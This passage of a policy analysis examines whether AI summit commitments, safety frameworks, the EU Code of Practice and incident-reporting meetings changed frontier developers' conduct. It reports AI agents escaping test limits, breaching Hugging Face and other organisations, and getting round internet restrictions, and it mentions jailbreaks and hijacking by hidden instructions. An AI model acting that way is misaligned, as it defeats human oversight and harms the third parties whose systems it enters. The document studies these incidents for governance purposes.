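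The organisers would compare the spread of scores within each group, after removing the part due to chance. In an invented example, the standard deviation of the guided teams' scores might fall from 5 points to 2.5, when chance alone would produce 2. Because variances add, the part due to differences in method would have fallen from √(5² − 2²), or 4.6 points, to √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5. With six teams in a group, an estimated spread could easily be wrong by a third, so the organisers would have to repeat the exercise on several models.

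They would also need to check that the teams were not agreeing on a wrong answer. The new tasks could include some that the developer's engineers had already got the model to solve after weeks of work. The guidance would have improved the testing if the guided teams' scores converged because the lowest ones rose towards the engineers' result, while the other teams' scores stayed as scattered as before. If both groups' scores converged equally, something else would be the cause, perhaps practice with the model or habits the teams already shared.

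## Have companies kept the promises they made at AI summits?

Reliable tests make people safer only if companies act on bad results. Since 2023, developers have repeatedly promised governments that they would do so, or at least explain how they decide. They have mostly published what they promised to. Few companies are known to have held back a model or stopped training one, and meetings are seldom the best explanation for those decisions.

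The last column of this table scores each promise against the five levels of effect, counting only what most signatories have shown in public:

| Date | Promise | Who made it | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2023 | White House commitments on testing, security and openness | 16 companies | Second, and third on some points |
| October 2023 | Safety policies for the Bletchley summit | 6 companies | Second |
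| May 2024 | Safety frameworks, promised in Seoul | 16 companies, later 20 | Third |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Third |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | AI developers | Second |
| September 2026 | White House accord | 6 companies | Second |

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

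The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged about 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 got no points. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, which doesn't match its company scores.) Security teams have good reasons to disclose little, so some companies may protect their models better than they scored. They have less excuse for averaging 34 per cent on rewards for outsiders who report flaws, since those rewards only work if outsiders know about them.

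Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they all belonged to the US institute's consortium, but membership is only the first level of effect. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. The highest average was 92 per cent, for marking AI-made images and sound, but it is inflated because companies that make neither got full marks.

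Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. The Forum had published guidance on carrying out such commitments, so its meetings may have helped. But its six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The higher scores therefore seem to reflect which companies joined the Forum rather than the effect of joining. Inflection, the seventh early signatory, never joined and scored 37 per cent, but one small company doesn't make a reliable comparison with six large ones.

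Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked six AI developers for their safety policies. The companies published them on 27 October 2023, the day the government issued its list of good practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. For each of the 42 practices, fifteen researchers gave a company two points if it clearly met the practice and one if it possibly did. Anthropic got 82 per cent of the points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

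These scores are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the summit's influence, because the companies wrote their policies before they could read the list, unless officials had shown them drafts. Meta lost many of its points because it let anyone download its models, which makes misuse harder to monitor. Meta chose to do this deliberately and defended it openly. All six companies got credit for doing AI safety research, a practice the reviewers thought was probably too vague.

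Most of the companies lost points for not having published a policy on what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Only Anthropic had one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. At the Seoul summit seven months later, governments asked for such policies and set a deadline.

### Twelve safety frameworks out of twenty

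The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, is more specific than the earlier promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They could change their approach later if they told the public and explained why.

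METR, a non-profit evaluator, introduced this idea in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted frameworks before the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on all three companies' frameworks. METR was a norm entrepreneur in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, and the summit helped the norm spread.

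The number of frameworks rose quickly around the deadline of February 2025. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. Soon after the deadline, an early version of its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had 11. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, December 2025) put the total at 12. By then four more companies had signed the commitments, bringing the number of signatories to 20. The twelfth framework came from one of those four, the chip maker Nvidia.

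This pattern is the best evidence that a summit changed what companies wrote down. The number grew by eight in about six months, then by one in the rest of 2025, and it would probably have risen more steadily if companies had been moving towards frameworks anyway. Experts were also drafting the EU's Code of Practice during those six months, so some companies may have been preparing for European law. But Naver, a Korean company, and G42, an Emirati one, both published frameworks too, and they would have had less reason to prepare for it.

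The other eight signatories did not publish a framework. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung wrote about the AI on its own devices, but METR counts neither as a framework. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax had published nothing similar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, by then called Z.ai.

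Signing made no visible difference among Chinese developers. None of the three that signed had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had no framework either. Chinese companies are subject to their own government's AI rules, so they may have seen little to gain from writing a framework for foreign readers.

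Consultants also helped the practice spread. Campos (2025) said in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI, which he founded, helped write G42's framework. A company can therefore satisfy a summit promise without its own staff learning much. SaferAI also grades published frameworks, including G42's, so it has partly graded its own work.

### What the frameworks require

METR compared the 12 frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

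| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

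The companies agreed most on measures they could adopt without delaying a launch. The Seoul text asked every company to set thresholds, but according to METR, three frameworks had none. Only six frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) included conditions for halting both development and deployment. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had already concluded that most of the original signatories had not met every part of their promise.

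A framework can also include an element without making it firm. In SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this is a severe standard for a young industry. But a company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better without inventing new practices.

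Vague wording caused many of the low scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, without making clear who would make the final decision. They described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable criteria. Suppose a company promises to pause if its model poses an unacceptable risk of helping criminals with cyberattacks. After a worrying test, its managers can decide that the risk is acceptable, and nobody outside can show that they broke the promise. An internal audit might at least allow somebody inside the company to object, but seven of the 12 frameworks got no points for internal audit.

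Outsiders therefore rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they were still working on it. A company could have given either answer without following its framework in its daily work.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to manage the severe risks those models pose. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet that duty. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, small firms, academics and copyright holders, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. They produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led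 the work on safety (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

Participants could comment on a draft, see what the experts had changed and comment again, so they were in contact for much longer than they would be at a summit. However, Checkel thought private discussion among specialists was most persuasive, and this consultation involved 1,000 people. The extra rounds seem to have made the text more precise. The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, while the Code requires them to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. An official can therefore check whether a company has defined a tier above its current model, but would find it much harder to check a promise to avoid "severe" risk.

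According to the page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai took no public position.

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may comply by other means. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear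 what would count as a violation.

Whether Meta and Mistral signed the Code was a poor guide to what they published. Meta rejected the Code but published a fuller framework, and rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's rankings. The Institute reported that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all published or expanded frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Mistral signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments, but it had no public framework and came last. It may not have broken the Code, because the Code requires companies to give their frameworks to the AI Office rather than the public, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models.

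Meta's case suggests that the law mattered more than the signature. The drafting rounds were still useful because they turned a general legal duty into tasks that engineers could carry out. The law gave companies a reason to do those tasks whether or not the discussions had persuaded them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, predicted that the Code would push developers towards safer practices. The fuller frameworks support that prediction, but only as it applies to paperwork.

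### New Delhi and the White House accord

The promises made at the next summit were easier to keep. In February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Within hours Cyrus Hodes, whose organisation AI Safety Connect was holding an industry meeting alongside the summit, complained that they covered only "data insights and multilingual evaluations". The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* reports that he wanted companies to explain how they assess risks before deployment and who is accountable for failures.

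Hodes's complaint was fair, although he ran a group that campaigns for more ambitious promises. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a developer has published test results in Hindi or Telugu. Such tests are worthwhile, as the Network's joint exercises showed, but a developer could run them without delaying a launch. Downs and his co-authors would call this shallow cooperation, and the companies at Seoul had promised more than this.

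The White House accord of September 2026 concerned how companies govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). They accepted no legal penalty for breaking it. But CNA reported deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards for internal controls, and outsiders can easily check whether the companies meet them.

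The auditors will do some good only if they can see dangerous test results and the emails about what to do with them, as well as the written framework. Unless the companies agree to publish the findings, the public may learn only that the audit took place.

### Anthropic changes its pledge to pause

For several years, Anthropic promised in its framework to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, days after the New Delhi summit, dropped that promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

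Competition best explains this change. A promise to wait regardless of what others do is the hardest kind to keep, as the payoff table for release dates illustrated. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's revised framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

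The Institute is not neutral, because one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. But independent experts assigned the grades, and one concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stelling and colleagues had finished their assessment before Anthropic's change. They also warned that several companies measured their risks against their competitors', which could lower everyone's standards over time.

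It is debatable whether Anthropic broke the promise it made in Seoul. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for companies that fall behind their competitors. But the text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic also kept some demanding practices, including outside review of its risk reports. Its defenders could argue that a pause by one careful developer would mainly help less careful ones, and that it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. This is a reasonable case for changing the policy, but anyone who makes it concedes the sceptics' main point, that a voluntary promise tends not to last once keeping it alone would put a company at a serious disadvantage.

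By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to the Institute. Their condition was that well-funded competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and neither company offered to stop first.

### The pauses of summer and autumn

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Both companies then paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had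 halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The incidents are the best explanation for these pauses, which came within weeks of the intrusions. Anthropic stopped the kind of testing in which its models had escaped. Neither company's condition for a joint pause had been met, because their competitors hadn't agreed to stop. The European Commission's enforcement powers, due to begin on 2 August, may have played some part, but that date had been public for a year and wouldn't explain why Anthropic's measures matched its own failures so closely.

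OpenAI's safety framework may have influenced what the company did after the attack. According to METR, the framework requires safeguards even during development for models whose abilities are dangerous enough to reach its "Critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in hacking, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. This decision matched the written rule, which is the fourth level of effect. Only part of the credit belongs to the Seoul summit, because OpenAI already had a framework before it and had just seen what its agents could do.

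Anthropic had held back its Mythos model earlier in the year without a public accident to prompt it. Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written programs to exploit them. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the models that companies judged too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. The public had to wait until June for a successor with more safeguards. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend that model within days, on grounds of national security. Anthropic held Mythos back because of what it had learned about the model, and probably lost some sales as a result. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself, but Anthropic had been writing policies for doing so before any summit asked for them.

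OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September. After an agent got round internet restrictions during training, the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. Cancelling a planned release because of a bad test result is close to the fifth level, and it is consistent with what OpenAI promised in Seoul. But the company was under intense scrutiny after two months of incidents, so its decision is weaker evidence of what it would do after a similar result in a year with fewer incidents.

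The pledge to host outside evaluators seems to have spread through competition instead. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). After Anthropic's public offer, OpenAI would have looked worse if it had said nothing, particularly so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

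Meetings may have helped too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing common standards in their working group since July, and evaluators could easily have come up there before Amodei wrote about them. Minutes of those meetings would show whether OpenAI had already discussed the idea. Either way, the pledge is only at the second level until the evaluators are at work and can report something the company dislikes.

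### A record of thresholds and delays

The accord's auditors could find out whether the Seoul promise affects decisions by asking each company for every test since May 2024 in which a model reached or nearly reached a threshold in the framework then in force. For each test, they would record what the company did next, what its competitors were about to release, and whether an accident or a legal deadline was close in time. They would also need every earlier version of the framework, with dates, to check whether the company had moved the threshold.

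Companies that had no framework before Seoul, such as Amazon and Microsoft, would provide the most useful evidence. If they delayed models that had reached a threshold, without pressure from a recent accident or new law, and cited the framework internally as the reason, then a summit promise would have changed a costly decision. If they usually released on time, or rewrote the threshold shortly before a model reached it, the Seoul commitments would have produced little besides documents.

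## Has incident reporting changed since the meetings about it?

Incidents are harder for a company to keep private than safety test results, because they often happen on someone else's computers. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which their AI agents did something unauthorised during training or testing. That count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, whose own tally is over 80. The disclosures followed NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, but they also followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which gave every developer a reason to check its own agents.

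### The choices in a reporting norm

A case at UK AISI shows why the definition of an incident matters. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents that the institute was testing on hacking challenges tried to act against real people and organisations over the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the institute reported that all the attempts failed and that it knew of no real harm.

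UK AISI published the case in its *Incident Report*, though it would have had nothing to report under a rule that counts only harm. It might also have had nothing to report under a rule that counts only broken instructions because, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, the institute had not told the agents what they must not do online.

Near misses are useful to report because they are more common than disasters and can expose a weak safeguard before anyone gets hurt. But the reports can also overwhelm whoever receives them. Suppose an authority has time to study 200 reports a year and gets 2,000, of which ten are urgent. If it picks reports at random, it will on average study only one of the ten. It therefore needs a way to sort reports by severity, or a separate channel for near misses.

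Who should receive an incident notice depends on what it is for, and a developer that tells only one group leaves the others unable to act. A firm whose server an agent entered has to change its passwords and search its records. Other developers want to know how the agent got out so they can check their own tests. An authority can compare cases across companies, and the public can judge whether a company deserves trust.

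Fast notice matters most to the victim. The Mitiga executive notes that companies typically keep system logs for 90 days, so a victim that hears of an intrusion 84 days after it happened may have six days left to save the evidence. But an early notice may be wrong about the cause. A rule can allow for this with a short first notice and a full report later.

Companies that report incidents need protection from fines and lawsuits, while their engineers may need protection from the company. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a set of slides for NIST's workshop, Turri (2026) proposed a channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures in detail without fear of reprisal. However, an authority can't easily ask follow-up questions of someone it can't identify.

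### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what to share and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried out information sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

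The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to steal a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's skill at hacking or its ability to act autonomously

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their safeguards, tests or incident plans. The managers in the Nanchang business associations passed on less news when it could help a rival win customers, so this ban on commercial use should make sharing less risky for competing members.

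In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous ends. In May, a Forum issue brief said the first year of sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

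Outsiders can check little of this. They know the categories and the permitted uses, but neither document gives the number of items shared, names a company that shared one or describes a safeguard that changed as a result. The signatures put the agreement at the second level of effect, and the evidence for any higher level comes from the companies' own association. The Forum could strengthen its case without exposing secrets by publishing a yearly count of the items shared and the safeguards members changed as a result.

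The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. It argues that companies will stop being candid if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and that voluntary channels are usually better for near misses. But a voluntary channel lets a company decide that a warning sign isn't worth mentioning.

OpenAI had such signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents were using software called Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage.

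Models that escape a test seem to fit the Forum's third category, so OpenAI could have warned the other five members weeks before the attack. Whether it did is not public. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July, according to The Space Lab's *Trump's White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). A clear warning in May would have given Anthropic reason to look sooner. But OpenAI may not have understood what it was seeing, in which case an agreement to share information would not have helped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

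### From the May workshop to the October practices

More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on 14 May, according to MeriTalk. The workshop built on earlier meetings. Its opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), took its definition of an attack on an AI system from a playbook associated with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes rehearsals in which companies and officials had already practised responding to AI incidents and sharing information about them.

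On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the document defines an "SI control incident". According to National Law Review, in such an incident agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break stated or implied limits on their task or on human oversight. A control near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

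Neither definition requires harm. The UK institute's 19 failed actions could therefore count as control incidents, because agents that target real organisations go beyond the implied limits of a test. If a criminal hijacks an agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page, the agent counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. The Mitiga executive sees this as a blind spot for companies that use agents. Those companies can still treat a hijacked agent as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but would have to look elsewhere for guidance.

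Three of the ten practices concern reporting. A developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and give the security staff of those affected timelines and transcripts. It should meet its legal duties, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should explain what the agents did without permission, why they did it, and which systems they broke into. The developer should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

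NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, came out in November. Participants recommended common report formats, consistent terms, and contract clauses on notifying customers of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST promised to study reporting needs further, but MeriTalk notes that NIST set no deadlines. NIST probably drafted much of the report before October, because the report describes a document much like the practices as still to come.

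Several ideas from the May slides can be compared with these later texts:

| Idea in the May slides | Speaker's organisation | Position by November |
|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks on AI from harm by AI | NIST | Kept, and NIST is considering separate guidance for each |
| Count a malfunction as an incident only if it caused harm | NIST | Dropped in the practices, which also count a loss of control without harm |
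| Keep voluntary sharing apart from legal reporting | Frontier Model Forum | Kept, with legal reports first and voluntary ones afterwards |
| Tie reporting to a precise definition | Frontier Model Forum | Partly kept, though "significant" actions and "implicit" limits leave room for judgement |
| Create a mandatory federal store of reports | Carnegie Mellon University | Not adopted, since the new reports to NIST and the NSA are voluntary |
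| Let engineers report anonymously | Carnegie Mellon University | Absent from National Law Review's summary of the practices |
| Keep records of AI systems before anything goes wrong | Carnegie Mellon University | Partly kept, since the workshop report stresses detailed records of models and agents |

The practices reflect the Forum's ideas somewhat more than Carnegie Mellon's. A sceptic could see industry influence in this, especially since members of a task group in NIST's AI Consortium gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But NIST has no power to make companies report, so a mandatory store would need a new law. The Forum also wanted reporting rules to use concrete thresholds or categories of harm, but the practices adopted a looser definition that covers more events.

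### The July attack as a rival explanation

The workshop doesn't explain why the three agencies wrote about agents that exceed their limits. In May, Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction included false answers, flattery and models that meet a target by cheating, but not an agent that breaks out of a test. One panel at the workshop discussed agents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and by early August Anthropic and UK AISI had disclosed incidents of their own.

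The practices appeared 155 days after the workshop and 97 days after the attack began. The attack best explains their subject and probably their timing. The workshop may have influenced their form. NIST had already asked there whether its general guidance on computer security incidents was enough for AI, and the practices build on that guidance.

The attack also explains the developers' conduct better than the workshop does. The workshop could have changed anything on its own only in the eight weeks between the two events. In the best-documented case from those weeks, OpenAI saw its models reaching the internet and let the evaluation continue. After the attack, developers came under public pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that others in the industry wanted a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report.

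The case that the workshop affected incident reporting is stronger for Hugging Face. NIST's programme lists Ian Reynolds, a member of its staff, on the panel about who is responsible when agents cause incidents. Two months later, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start. The company may have learned something at the Gaithersburg workshop, but a company that stores other people's models has good reason to tell its users about a break-in anyway.

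### How long disclosure took

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned they had already been cancelled. OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents by 20 July, and journalists were asking its president about it on 23 July.

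OpenAI's full account followed on 26 August, along with an outside review by METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July. The review therefore did not cover the warnings from May and June.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and published on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

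For the remaining cases, the dates come from the Mitiga executive's article. Mitiga sells security services to companies that might become victims, so its executive has an interest in drawing attention to slow notice. In this table, a delay runs from the start of the event:

| Organisation and incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to victim or authority | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
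| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | Late July | Unknown | 30 July | At least 91 days to publication for the earliest |
| Google: three companies breached | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed about four months later | About 120 days to confirmation |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 20 July | By 20 July, but the victim already knew | By 23 July | At most 9 days to notice and 12 to publication |
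| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Unknown | Unknown | 72 days to discovery |
| UK AISI: 19 actions on the internet | 25–28 July | 28 July | Unknown | 4 August | 10 days to publication |
| OpenAI: Australian government's Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | 84 days after the breach | Unknown | 84 days to notice |
| Meta: unspecified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between July and October | Unknown |

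Hugging Face disclosed first, and OpenAI was the first developer to disclose, although Anthropic's and Google's incidents had begun earlier.

Where the date of discovery is known, publication followed quickly. OpenAI published within days and UK AISI after seven days. Anthropic took at most about ten days, if it began its review after OpenAI's disclosure. The longest known delays came before discovery. Anthropic did not notice the false tip for 72 days. A rule giving developers two days from discovery to report would not have helped the Philadelphia police during that time, so better monitoring would have helped them more.

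The table can't show whether reporting became faster after the workshop, because it has no baseline. The only incident in it that clearly began before 14 May is Anthropic's, and Anthropic did not discover it until July. An investigator would need the same dates for a series of earlier incidents, including any that companies kept private.

Reporting of recent incidents also looks faster than it is, because those that take longer to disclose are not yet public. Suppose two incidents happen on the 15th of every month from April to October, and companies always disclose one after 10 days and the other after 120. A table drawn up on 31 October will include both incidents for April, May and June, with an average delay of 65 days, but only the quickly disclosed ones from July onwards, with an average delay of 10 days. Reporting will seem to have become more than six times faster, although no company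 has changed its conduct.

### What the law requires

Some developers already had legal duties to report when NIST held its workshop. These are the main ones for frontier models:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| **Who must hear** | State Office of Emergency Services | The state | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
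| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay", with limits of 2 to 15 days in the Code of Practice |
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report can be brief, and a final one is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and protects certain safety staff from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

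These laws might not have required anyone to report the July attack. California's definition of a reportable incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion that injured nobody would usually not meet that definition. The Next Web reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test.

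The law also doesn't explain the timing of the disclosures well. By July, the European duty had applied for almost a year and California's for six months. Approaching European fines may have encouraged Anthropic to publish, but they can't explain UK AISI's decision, because the institute is not a developer. The New York law will provide a clearer test, because its 72-hour limit is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. A US Senate bill would also give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

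Laws also differ in the information they require. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lists 29 items that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory. The items include when the event happened, how severe the harm was and what the system was doing. If officials in California and Brussels both collected these items, they could compare cases and recognise when two reports describe the same incident.

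The OECD can't make anyone file a report, and its framework sets no deadline for filing one. But its work may have influenced NIST. Raunak and Cihon's working definition refers to harm from the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system, which closely follows the wording the OECD adopted in 2024. The workshop's participants were still asking for common formats 15 months after the OECD published one, so agreeing on a format had not been enough to get people to use it.

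### The eight weeks before the attack

An investigator could use company incident logs from January 2025 onwards to separate the workshop's effect from the attack's, recording when staff discovered each incident or near miss, whom they told and when. The most useful entries would be those from 14 May to 10 July 2026, after the workshop but before the attack. If companies that sent staff to Gaithersburg began to tell victims or authorities sooner in those weeks, or to report more near misses, while similar companies that stayed away did not, that would be evidence that the workshop had some effect. If both groups changed only after 11 July, the attack would be the better explanation. The investigator should count near misses as well as incidents, because eight weeks may contain too few incidents to compare and because few laws require companies to report near misses.

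## Can meetings spread safety norms between rival governments?

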